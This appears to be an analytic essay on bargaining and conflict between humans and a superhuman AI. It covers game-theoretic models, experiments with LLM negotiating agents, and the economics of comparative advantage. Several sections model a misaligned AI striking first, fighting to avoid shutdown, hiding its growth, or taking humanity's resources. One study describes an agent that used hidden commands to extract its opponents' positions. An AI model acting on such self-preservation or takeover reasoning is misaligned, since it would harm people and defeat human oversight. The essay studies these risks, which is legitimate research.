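Intelligence does not appear in the formula. If the AI has patience of 0.9 and the humans 0.99, the AI gets only about 9 units even when it makes the first offer. A highly intelligent AI might well be in that position if its developer plans to replace it in six months. Mohseni's assumption that bargaining power, including patience, grows with capability is therefore a substantial one.

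However, responding faster can give a player the same kind of advantage as being more patient. Suppose a deal loses 1 per cent of its value for both sides with each day of delay, but the AI needs one day to prepare a counteroffer and a human government needs ten. The AI then loses 1 per cent by refusing an offer, while the humans lose almost 10 per cent. The formula gives the AI about 91 units, even though the two sides are equally patient. Humans could narrow the gap by preparing counteroffers in advance or by letting their own AI systems respond.

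Information can also be worth a lot. Suppose an AI sells a service that costs it nothing to provide, and the human buyer is equally likely to value it at 60 units or at 100. The AI names one price, which the buyer can take or leave. If it can't tell which buyer it faces, it should ask for 60, because a price of 100 would succeed only half the time and bring in 50 on average. If it can predict what the buyer will pay, it can charge each buyer the full value and earn 80 on average. The buyers' average gain then falls from 20 to zero.

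In Chicken, by contrast, the AI loses its best outcome because it can predict the human. The results differ because the AI makes the take-it-or-leave-it demand when it sells the service, while in Chicken the human in effect makes it.

### Who can commit first

An AI may be much better than a person at binding itself to a course of action. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, starts from this possibility. In the model, two AIs, Alice and Bob, want the same resource. Before they bargain, each can commit to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. They then announce their demands. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob split the resource accordingly. If not, each carries out its plan for failure.

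A program can base its decisions on the other side's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice will demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept. Otherwise she will insist on at least half, and fight if they disagree. DiGiovanni suggests several ways an AI might make such commitments. For instance, it could hand its decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, or use interpretability tools, which examine an AI's inner workings, to let others verify what it has committed to. People can sign contracts and stake their reputations, but they can't let others inspect how they will make their next decision.

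DiGiovanni's model covers bargaining between AIs, but the same ability would let an AI escape the trap in Chicken. To do so, the AI has to decide how it will respond to its prediction before the human chooses, and the human has to know that it has done this.

| Before the human chooses | Human's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes no commitment, and the human knows it will respond to its prediction | 4 | 2 |
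| The AI visibly commits to driving straight | 2 | 4 |
| The AI visibly commits to doing whatever it foresees the human doing | 3 | 3 |
| Each side commits to driving straight before learning of the other's commitment | 1 | 1 |

If the AI commits to driving straight, the human gets 2 for swerving and 1 for driving straight, and so swerves. If the AI commits to copying the human, the human gets 3 for swerving and 1 for driving straight, and also swerves.

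In a contest to commit first, the danger is the outcome in the bottom row of the table. DiGiovanni describes how Alice might cut off information about Bob's commitments until she is ready to make her own. Bob then has less reason to commit early, since doing so can't influence her. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob may do the same. In Chicken, an AI whose foresight puts it at a disadvantage could protect itself by avoiding information about the human's choice, but both drivers may crash if the human has already thrown away the steering wheel.

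DiGiovanni also defines credibility relative to the agents who need to believe a commitment. An AI might convince another AI by letting it inspect the relevant code, but a human who can't follow the code sees only a claim. If the human doubts the claim and drives straight, the AI's commitment hurts them both. The AI's bargaining power therefore depends partly on how well humans can check what it tells them. If no evidence can convince a human, it is hard for the AI to make either threats or reassurances believable.

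The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. It does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium, so commitments may well be incompatible. It also deals more with demands than with lasting promises, which may be harder for an AI to make if it could later become strong enough to break them.

### Experiments with unequal AI agents

Researchers have begun to test what happens when large language models (LLMs) of different ability bargain with each other. For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a marketplace in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting anyone.

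Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants exchanged actual goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all four runs and estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so these differences are sizeable. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent got $38 for the same bicycle from the same buyer. Anthropic cautions that its estimates may be too high if Opus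 agents were also better at finding promising deals.

The participants with weaker agents don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, participants rated deals by Haiku at 4.06 on average and deals by Opus at 4.05. They also ranked the results of all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. There is good reason to think the disadvantage wasn't obvious, but with so few people the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and some participants may have felt it.

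In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and houses, in simulated sales. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, negotiating with itself. When one of three weaker models replaced it as the buyer, the buyer paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and when a weaker model replaced it as the seller, the seller received 7 to 14 per cent less. Some buyers also revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

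The stronger models gained part of their advantage from the weaker models' mistakes. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the worst model accepted deals above its budget at a rate of almost 12 per cent. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, while the most capable models never did when they played against themselves. This kind of advantage might shrink against a competent human negotiator who checks the arithmetic.

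But Liang and Xu also found an advantage between two models that rarely made such mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 65 per cent of the gains from trade when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini kept 48 per cent. GPT-5.2 did better partly by holding out longer.

This pattern did not hold across companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept 27 per cent on average when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48 per cent when it sold to its top rivals. Liang and Xu can't say which differences in training caused this, but they conclude that a model's maker may matter more than its capability.

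Their experiment also tested how patience affects the outcome. They told both agents how much each side lost by waiting, and took their predictions from an equilibrium model in which the buyer has private information about demand. When the buyer had patience of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer's predicted share was 13 per cent, but LLM buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, the predicted share was 91 per cent, but LLM buyers got 71 per cent. More patient agents got larger shares, as predicted, but the splits were much closer to equal than the theory predicts. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experimental factors explained, but those factors together explained only about 15 per cent of all the variation.

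Knowing what the other side wants may not help much either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about their negotiating partners' preferences. The agents used it to build an accurate picture of those preferences early on, but they did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers strongly influenced the final terms. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which varied the agents' alternatives and time pressure, LLMs tended to concede more in a strong position and less in a weak one. These failures to use an advantage may disappear as models improve, but they show that skill at predicting people does not always come with skill at bargaining.

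Instructions can greatly affect a negotiation even when the agents are equally capable. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between them (more than 180,000 in the published version, according to MIT Sloan). All the agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in each one, while dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal. The agent that claimed the most used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal their positions. The ratings from its opponents, also AI agents, did reflect that something was wrong, placing it in the bottom 4 per cent for opponents' satisfaction with the negotiation.

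In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Its participants gave their instructions in an interview of less than ten minutes, whereas those in the competition had five days to test and refine their final instructions. This may explain much of the difference.

There is less direct evidence about people bargaining against AI. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 1,550 negotiations between people and their agents, but they reported how the two sides felt about the negotiations rather than who got the better terms. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several LLMs and with Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs customised for the task. People and LLMs earned similar totals when each group played among itself, but this doesn't show how they would divide the gains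 if they played each other. The Bayesian agents earned the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

We can learn little from these experiments about bargaining between humanity and a superhuman AGI. The stronger models are better than other models but not better than every human, and there is no established way to extrapolate from the gap between Opus and Haiku to a much larger one. Some agents lost money by accepting bad deals, but no agent could use force or impose losses on a party that refused to deal. A participant in Project Deal whose agent failed to sell a bicycle kept it, and the company made sure that everyone got paid. An AI negotiating over land or electricity might be able to cut off access if the talks failed, and a stronger AI might then get better terms without being better at haggling.

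## How do predictions of conflict change as the AI grows more powerful?

A more powerful AI is not always more likely to go to war with humans. In the standard model of bargaining before a war, an AI's growing power mainly worsens the peace terms humans can get, until they keep almost nothing. The danger of war is greatest when humans expect the AI to become much stronger soon, because they may prefer to fight while they still have a chance of winning. Both sides in these models can use force, unlike the negotiating agents in the experiments above.

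### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein start with a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. The AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not want, and neither side is certain to win a war. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it, or using violence. The AI attacks if it tries to permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. The table gives the humans' payoff first.

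| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same reasoning applies to the AI. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if they ignored each other.

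Only the order of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, that fighting destroys some of them, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that two attacks destroy more than one.

They argue that current law pushes the two sides into this game. A developer owns its AI and may delete it at will, and the state would help the developer if the AI resisted. The developer gains by replacing a misaligned AI with a better one, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. The threat of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects deletion, because it has nothing more to lose.

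The prisoner's dilemma disappears if each side needs the other. Suppose a one-sided attack would ruin so much of what the attacker relies on that attacking is worth only 2,500. Each side then does best by leaving a peaceful opponent alone, though it should still attack an opponent that is about to attack. This game is a stag hunt, or assurance game, with one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs might start from such a game, but they concentrate on the prisoner's dilemma, partly because it is the hardest to escape.

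Peace is an equilibrium only if humans and the AI depend on each other. If humans need the AI to run their power grid but the AI can manage without humans, attacking is still the AI's dominant strategy. Humans can foresee this, so they attack too. The game could therefore lose its peaceful equilibrium if the AI at first needs people to maintain its data centres but later has robots to do it.

### Rights and repeated trade

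Humans might avoid conflict by protecting the AI from deletion while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000.

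This kind of peace also requires a fairly weak AI. With the original numbers, exploiting the AI stops being worthwhile for humans before they give up 2,000, so an AI strong enough to expect 2,000 from a war would refuse. Humans might also withdraw the protection later, and an AI that expected this would have the same reason to attack as before.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations do. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could abolish the courts. But courts could enforce small deals, such as trading a new vaccine for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep its earnings, and the right to sue would discourage people from extorting those earnings. As a warning, they cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took so much wealth from merchants it accused of secretly practising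 Judaism that foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

In the model, each trade earns each side 3, and trading can continue until one side attacks. Attacking a peaceful partner earns 5,000 but ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it would have earned by attacking at the start.

This calculation treats distant payoffs as equal to immediate ones. With enough discounting, no number of trades is sufficient, although Salib and Goldstein remark that discounting would generally just mean more trades were needed. If each round's payoff is worth δ times as much as the previous round's, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). This is only 300 when δ is 0.99, and it exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994.

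How demanding that condition is depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, a discount factor of 0.9994 a day is equivalent to about 0.80 a year, which many companies and governments could meet. If they traded once a year, they would need a factor of 0.9994 a year, and hardly anyone is that patient. The model may also understate the value of peace, because it counts the gains from trade but not the 3,000 that each side has when neither attacks. If traders keep this as well, trade has to add only 2,000, and δ only has to be above 0.9985.

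The two sides must also not know when trade will end. In a known final round, attacking would be better than earning another 3, so by backward induction the attack would come in the first round. An AI is in much the same position if it expects humans to have nothing it wants after a certain date.

Even if the sides could trade for ever, mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If lasting trade is worth 5,100 to each, a side should attack unless it is at least 91 per cent sure that the other will trade. If trade is worth 10,000, 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is the risk-dominant choice, meaning the better one for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or attack. With their numbers, this is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000. They suggest that granting rights could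 build confidence by showing that humans intend to trade.

The cited evidence that trade promotes peace comes from conflicts between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they are weak evidence about a trading partner whose abilities grow quickly and may eventually exceed those of every human.

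Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, because such systems might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. In their game, however, even an AI certain of victory could still do better by trading. The two sides' payoffs at peace add up to 6,000, and an AI that could seize all of this without damage would still prefer to trade if trade were worth 7,000 to it. But a superhuman AGI could probably do more with human resources than humans do, so it might gain far more than 6,000 by taking them. Its choice would then depend on whether humans still had anything valuable to offer, which the next section discusses.

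### What each side would accept instead of war

In the game where each side either attacks or ignores the other, the two sides cannot negotiate. Goldstein adds negotiation by using the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 and Robert Powell later developed. The table compares a case where each side is equally likely to win with one where the AI is almost certain to win. Total resources equal 1 in both cases.

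| | Equal power | AI almost certain to win |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of victory | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Cost of war to the AI | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cost of war to humans | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| What the AI expects from war | 0.4 | 0.989 |
| What humans expect from war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Human shares that both sides prefer to war | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.011 |

The width of the range in the bottom row is the sum of the two costs, and the odds determine only its position. An AI that is almost certain to win can therefore still prefer peace, but it will leave humans with at most about 1 per cent.

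Much depends on whether war becomes cheaper as the AI grows stronger. In the version Goldstein uses, war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources, whoever wins. If that fraction is 0.2 and the AI's chance of victory is 0.99, the AI expects 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 from war, so humans could keep as much as 0.208. (The upper limit in his text seems to be a slip. With even odds, it would leave only one possible division, when in fact each side could have anything from 0.4 to 0.6.)

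Humans might therefore keep a fifth of everything, despite being almost certain to lose a war, if the war would destroy that much. This gives them a reason to increase what the AI would lose by fighting. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system, which would destroy resources valuable to the AI if it took over. The system would work only if the AI believed the threat and could not disable it, and setting it off by accident could be disastrous.

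Goldstein expects the costs of conflict to fall as the difference in power grows, which is why he thinks strategic models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. If he is right about the costs, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war shrinks towards a single point at which humans get nothing. But this result follows from the model, so the model still applies. Near that point, the AI is almost indifferent between a settlement and a war, so a slight concern for humans, or a slight use for them, could matter more than anything they could do in battle.

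Humans may also do best to give in if fighting would be hopeless and costly, so a very unequal contest could end without a war. Anyone who measured the danger only by the probability of war would then miss the most important change, which is that humans lose almost everything.

### Disagreement about who would win

Even when some divisions would leave both sides better off than war, bargaining can fail if they disagree about the odds of winning. Suppose they are equally strong and each would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins, but each believes it has a 0.65 chance of winning. Each then expects 0.55 from war, and no division can give both of them that much. In general, bargaining fails if each side is more optimistic about itself than the other side is, and their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by more than their combined losses from fighting.

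Goldstein calls this an information failure and gives several reasons to expect one between humans and AIs. A score on a test of AI capability does not give the probability of military victory. Humans and AIs have never fought a war, and nobody knows how well biological or chemical weapons, for example, would work against software or the machines it runs on. AIs may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side has a reason to bluff. People who assume that AIs will always be docile may put their chance of victory at 1 and see no need to bargain.

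A much stronger AI leaves less room for error if the losses from war also shrink. In the table's first case, bargaining can succeed when the two sides disagree by up to 0.2 about the AI's chance of winning, but in the second, a disagreement of about 0.01 is enough to prevent a deal. If humans thought the AI's chance was 0.97 when it was really 0.99, they would expect to get 0.02 from fighting, which is more than the 0.011 the AI would be willing to concede.

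People may find it easier to predict the winner of a very unequal contest. They would also be less willing to gamble if defeat were worse. If their losses from war were 0.1 instead of 0.01, they would not fight even with the same mistaken estimate. The greatest danger is probably an AI that is far stronger than people realise while they still think their losses would be small.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of the capabilities that matter in war, more research on how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AIs. Salib and Goldstein oppose a comprehensive right to privacy for AIs, partly because it would make the AIs' strength harder to estimate.

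### Fighting now because of what comes later

Two sides that agree about their odds of winning may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Goldstein considers this commitment problem especially difficult for humans and AIs. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from gaining on it, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

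Goldstein expects a similar shift in favour of AIs because more data and computing power have improved AI models quite predictably, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may increasingly help to improve AIs. He describes the resulting problem using two rounds of bargaining. A numerical example covering many years shows how strong the incentive to fight can be.

Suppose the contested resources produce 1 unit every year, and each side values each year's output at 0.9 times the previous year's. All output from this year on is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war this year gets all of it. Fighting itself lowers the humans' payoff by 1 and does not affect the AI's. The AI has a 0.5 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.99 chance from next year onwards.

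If humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year, the AI will be able to get 9.9 by fighting, so it will leave them no more than 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.09, and humans do better by fighting now. Even if war also reduced the AI's payoff by 1, waiting would be worth only about 2.

A lasting agreement could make both sides better off than war. If humans got 0.45 units every year, the agreement would be worth 4.5 to them and 5.5 to the AI, compared with 4 and 5 from war. But the AI would have no reason to honour it next year. The AI also cannot compensate humans in advance, because there is only 1 unit to give them this year.

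Expecting an AI to become superhuman can thus cause a war with it while it is still no more powerful than humans. The AI can follow the same reasoning, so it may strike first. It may also try to hide how fast it is improving.

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. Trade does make peace more valuable, but humans would still have reason to fear the future if the AI could later seize the gains from trade along with everything else. To lose that fear, they would need to believe that the AI would prefer to trade even when it was almost certain to win a conflict.

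The problem would disappear if the AI could bind itself to the agreement in one of the ways DiGiovanni suggests, but the commitment would have to convince humans and survive every later improvement to the AI. Goldstein also proposes making AIs citizens of democracies or creating a democratic AI state, since democracies almost never fight each other. The evidence for this comes from human democracies, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to AIs.

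In the example, humans have no reason to fight if a cap on the AI's capabilities keeps its chance of victory at or below two-thirds. Slower growth can also help. If the AI's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.99 in four equal yearly steps, humans still do better by fighting at once. If the rise takes five steps, peace is possible, but the AI has to let humans have nearly all the output until it reaches full strength, after which humans keep only 1 per cent. This fits a finding by Fearon, which Goldstein cites, that rational parties may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually.

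However, a cap may be hard to negotiate, because any agreement about self-improvement or an off-switch changes the balance of power. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves or to reproduce, since either could suddenly change the payoffs that peace depends on.

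Humans may be unsure whether the AI will become that strong. Suppose its chance of victory will either jump to 0.99 next year or stay at 0.5 permanently. On the terms most favourable to peace, humans should fight now only if they think the jump is more than about 34 per cent likely. A fairly small revision to the forecast could therefore change their decision, even if the AI has done nothing.

War is also worthwhile only if it prevents the later danger. If another developer will build an equally powerful AI next year, humans who win this year's war still lose almost everything a year later. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1.09 − 1, which is negative. This weakens the case for attacking any single AI, but it might lead people to favour attacking AI development everywhere.

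### An AI that expects humans to switch it off

An AI may have a reason to fight even if the balance of power stays the same. Suppose it gets 1 unit of value for every year it runs, with a discount factor of 0.99, and there is a 1 per cent chance that humans switch it off at the end of each year. If the AI accepts this risk, its future is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 units. If it could remove the risk for good, its future would be worth 100. It should therefore confront humans if this would remove the risk and the AI would lose less than about 50 units by fighting.

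For an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is only about 0.8, because the AI gives much less weight to the distant years it might lose. Greater power reduces what an AI would lose in a confrontation, so a patient AI may cross the threshold as it grows stronger, even if its goals don't change.

This comparison holds the humans' behaviour fixed, so it does not by itself show what happens in equilibrium. An AI that loses 60 from confrontation accepts a 1 per cent annual risk of being switched off, since 50 is better than 100 − 60 = 40. But if it is certain that humans will switch it off at the end of this year, it fights, because peace is then worth only 1. If humans also want to switch off an AI that they expect to fight, and to leave a peaceful one mostly alone, there are two equilibria, one peaceful and one with conflict. The peaceful one disappears once the AI's loss from confrontation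 falls below about 50. Comparing the AI's payoffs can therefore rule out peace but cannot guarantee it.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as another stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

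Schelling argued that enemies limit wars using focal points, which are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to recognise. An army may stop at a coastline, for example, or both sides may refrain from using nuclear weapons. Goldstein thinks many of these lines would be missing in a war with AIs. An AI may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for it sparing theirs, and biological weapons may not affect it. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

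He therefore suggests creating some symmetry. Humans could separate civilian AIs from military ones, or give AIs a territory such as Antarctica. They could also publish a "price list" that names, for each human city, a cluster of computers they would destroy if AIs destroyed that city. He takes this idea from the physicist Leo Szilard.

These measures depend on the humans' ability to retaliate. If total war against humans who held back were worth 0.5 to the AI instead of 0.3, the AI would have no reason to hold back, and limited war would no longer be an equilibrium. A clear line between permitted and forbidden attacks helps when both sides want to stop there, but it does little to restrain an AI that can cross it safely.

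### When the strongest takes everything

Gans begins with the extreme case of an AI that can take everything from everyone. He adapts the "jungle economy" of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which agents lose nothing by using force and the weak cannot join together. In the bargaining model, this corresponds to an AI that is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, so it would leave humans nothing.

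An AI with limited wants would leave some resources untouched. Gans's paperclip maker at first needs certain metals and has no use for most other things. It takes everything only if it can learn to make paperclips from almost anything.

The result also changes if gaining power takes a lot of resources. Suppose humans range in strength from 0 to 1, and that they hold equal shares of one unit of resources. An AI that reaches strength s can take s units. If reaching that strength uses s²/2 units, the AI does best to overpower everyone, which leaves it half of all resources for paperclips. If it uses s² units, the AI does best to stop at s = 0.5, because overpowering any stronger human would use more resources than that human owns. It then takes half of all resources, uses a quarter to gain power and has a quarter left.

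This calculation leaves out what humans would do while they were still stronger than the AI. The rules of the jungle would let them take whatever it had collected. If they could also plan ahead and form alliances, they would have the same reason to act early as the humans in the preventive war example.

Gans then argues that the AI might choose to limit its own power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain power as quickly as possible, the paperclip maker would need an AI that specialises in gaining power. But that AI would become stronger than the paperclip maker and use all resources to gain more power, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip maker would face the same control problem that humans faced when they built it. If the paperclip maker foresees this, it will not switch the other AI on.

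Gans's argument depends heavily on its assumption about self-improvement. An AI that could modify itself directly while keeping its goals would not need to create a rival. It might also build a specialist whose only goal was more paperclips. Gans holds that the control problem requires conflicting interests, so such a specialist would pose no threat to its maker.

A superhuman AGI would be better than any human at giving other AIs the goals it wanted them to have, if that is possible at all. Restraint is therefore most plausible in an AI that can see the danger but can't yet solve it. While the AI held back, its power might grow more slowly, and humans would have less reason to strike early. But they would have to know that it was holding back, and that nobody else was about to switch on an AI built to gain power.

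## Do humans keep anything to trade with an AI that is better at everything?

Humans would almost always have something to sell to an AI that is better than they are at every task, because even such an AI has to choose how to use its time. But they might not earn enough to live on, because the AI could get more from the land and energy that support a person than from anything the person can do for it. Once it needs nothing from humans, trade gives it no reason to leave them any resources. Their welfare then depends on its goals, on what it would lose by taking what they have, and on any enforceable limits.

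### Why the better producer still trades

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or carry out 50 repairs, and a human can write 1 report or carry out 2 repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two reports for each repair, while the human gives up only half a report. Economists say the human has a *comparative advantage* in repairs, meaning that the human gives up less other work to do them.

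The human and the AI both gain if the human does one repair in exchange for one report. The human spends half an hour on the repair and receives a report that would have taken an hour. The AI spends 36 seconds on the report and receives a repair that would have taken 72 seconds. Any exchange rate between half a report and two reports per repair leaves both better off, and this range stays the same if the AI becomes ten times faster at both tasks.

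In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies this reasoning to jobs. He accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid work. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value if an AI uses it to work as a doctor for an hour, and $2,000 if the AI works as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI instead would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering work.

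This argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without limiting the number of humans. Smith suggests computing power, which AI needs and human brains do not. He says cheaper computing would not defeat the argument, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and so would give up more by diverting any of it to the work that humans do.

### The cost of supporting a person

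The calculation with reports and repairs leaves out the resources needed to keep the human alive. A person does 16 repairs in an eight-hour day, which the AI could do in about 19 minutes. If the land and energy that support the person for a day could run another AI for an hour, they would yield 50 repairs instead of 16. An owner who cared only about repairs would stop supporting the person, even though the person still had a comparative advantage. If the AI were ten times faster, it could do the day's 16 repairs in under two minutes, and the owner would stop supporting even a person who needed very little land and energy.

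This is roughly what happened to horses. They had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables in cities and people to look after them, and motor vehicles made those resources more valuable elsewhere. People still keep horses for entertainment, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, but they keep far fewer than before.

Smith discusses the horses himself and makes an exception to his argument. Humans and AI both need energy, so if energy were the only limit on computing power, it might be profitable to starve humans to run more AI. He considers this unlikely because chips are so hard to make, and cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he added a preface supporting laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy.

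A superhuman AGI would weaken both safeguards. It would be better than people at designing and building chip factories, so it could work to remove the bottleneck. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, but many strategic models start from an AI that successfully demands ownership of its own means of production, which he lists as a separate worry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that superintelligent AIs would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, which he puts at $170 billion. That fraction is $77, and Arnault doesn't give strangers $77 just because he would hardly miss it.

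Humans might also be unable to buy their sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it at more than $77 and had no cheaper way of getting one. Yudkowsky adds that comparative advantage did not make trading with Native Americans more profitable for Europeans than taking their land, since the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour.

Smith and Yudkowsky therefore agree about the economics and differ mainly about what will be scarce. If chips are the bottleneck, humans and AI can both use energy without much conflict. If energy or land is the bottleneck, every unit that humans consume reduces AI output.

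### Wages when machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which production combines many tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises as technology improves. The tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

The table applies the equations of Korinek and Suh's baseline model to an economy with 100 units of capital per worker. It assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for doing less of another. It also assumes that one unit of capital does as much as one worker at any task machines can do. These numbers are illustrative and are not Korinek and Suh's own.

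| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 55 | 31 |
| 95% | 87 | 19 |
| 99% | 101 | 1.0 |
| All | 101 | 1 |

Wages rise at first because workers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, and those tasks limit total output. But when very few such tasks remain, there are more than enough workers to do them. The remaining workers have to compete with machines, so a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

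The table keeps the amount of capital fixed. In the full model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, since more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if enough complex tasks always remain, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 5 and within 20 years, and in both cases the economy grows much faster while wages collapse. Scarce minerals or other fixed resources worsen the collapse, although automated innovation can raise wages.

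They also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society reserves for humans even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing. However, the customers who prefer a human priest are presumably human, so their spending would move income between people but would not bring in resources from an AI without that preference.

Full automation does not necessarily mean low pay. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that wages approach what the computing power needed to replace human work could earn in other uses. In Smith's example, a fifth of the AI's computing power could replace the human doctor. If that fifth could earn $400 doing engineering, using it to replace a doctor who produces $200 would be wasteful. If it could earn only $10, no employer would pay the doctor more than $10. Smith's optimism about wages thus depends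 on computing power staying valuable. But Restrepo also finds that labour's share of national income approaches zero, because computing power grows faster than the human workforce.

Workers can have a strong bargaining position even when their wages are low. When machines can do 99 per cent of tasks, each worker in the table earns about as much as a unit of capital, yet a strike by all workers would stop production because nobody would do the remaining 1 per cent. Once machines can do every task, a general strike reduces output by about 1 per cent. Human leverage can therefore disappear quite suddenly, after wages have fallen. Until then, only people who can act together can use it.

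### What an AI would pay for human help

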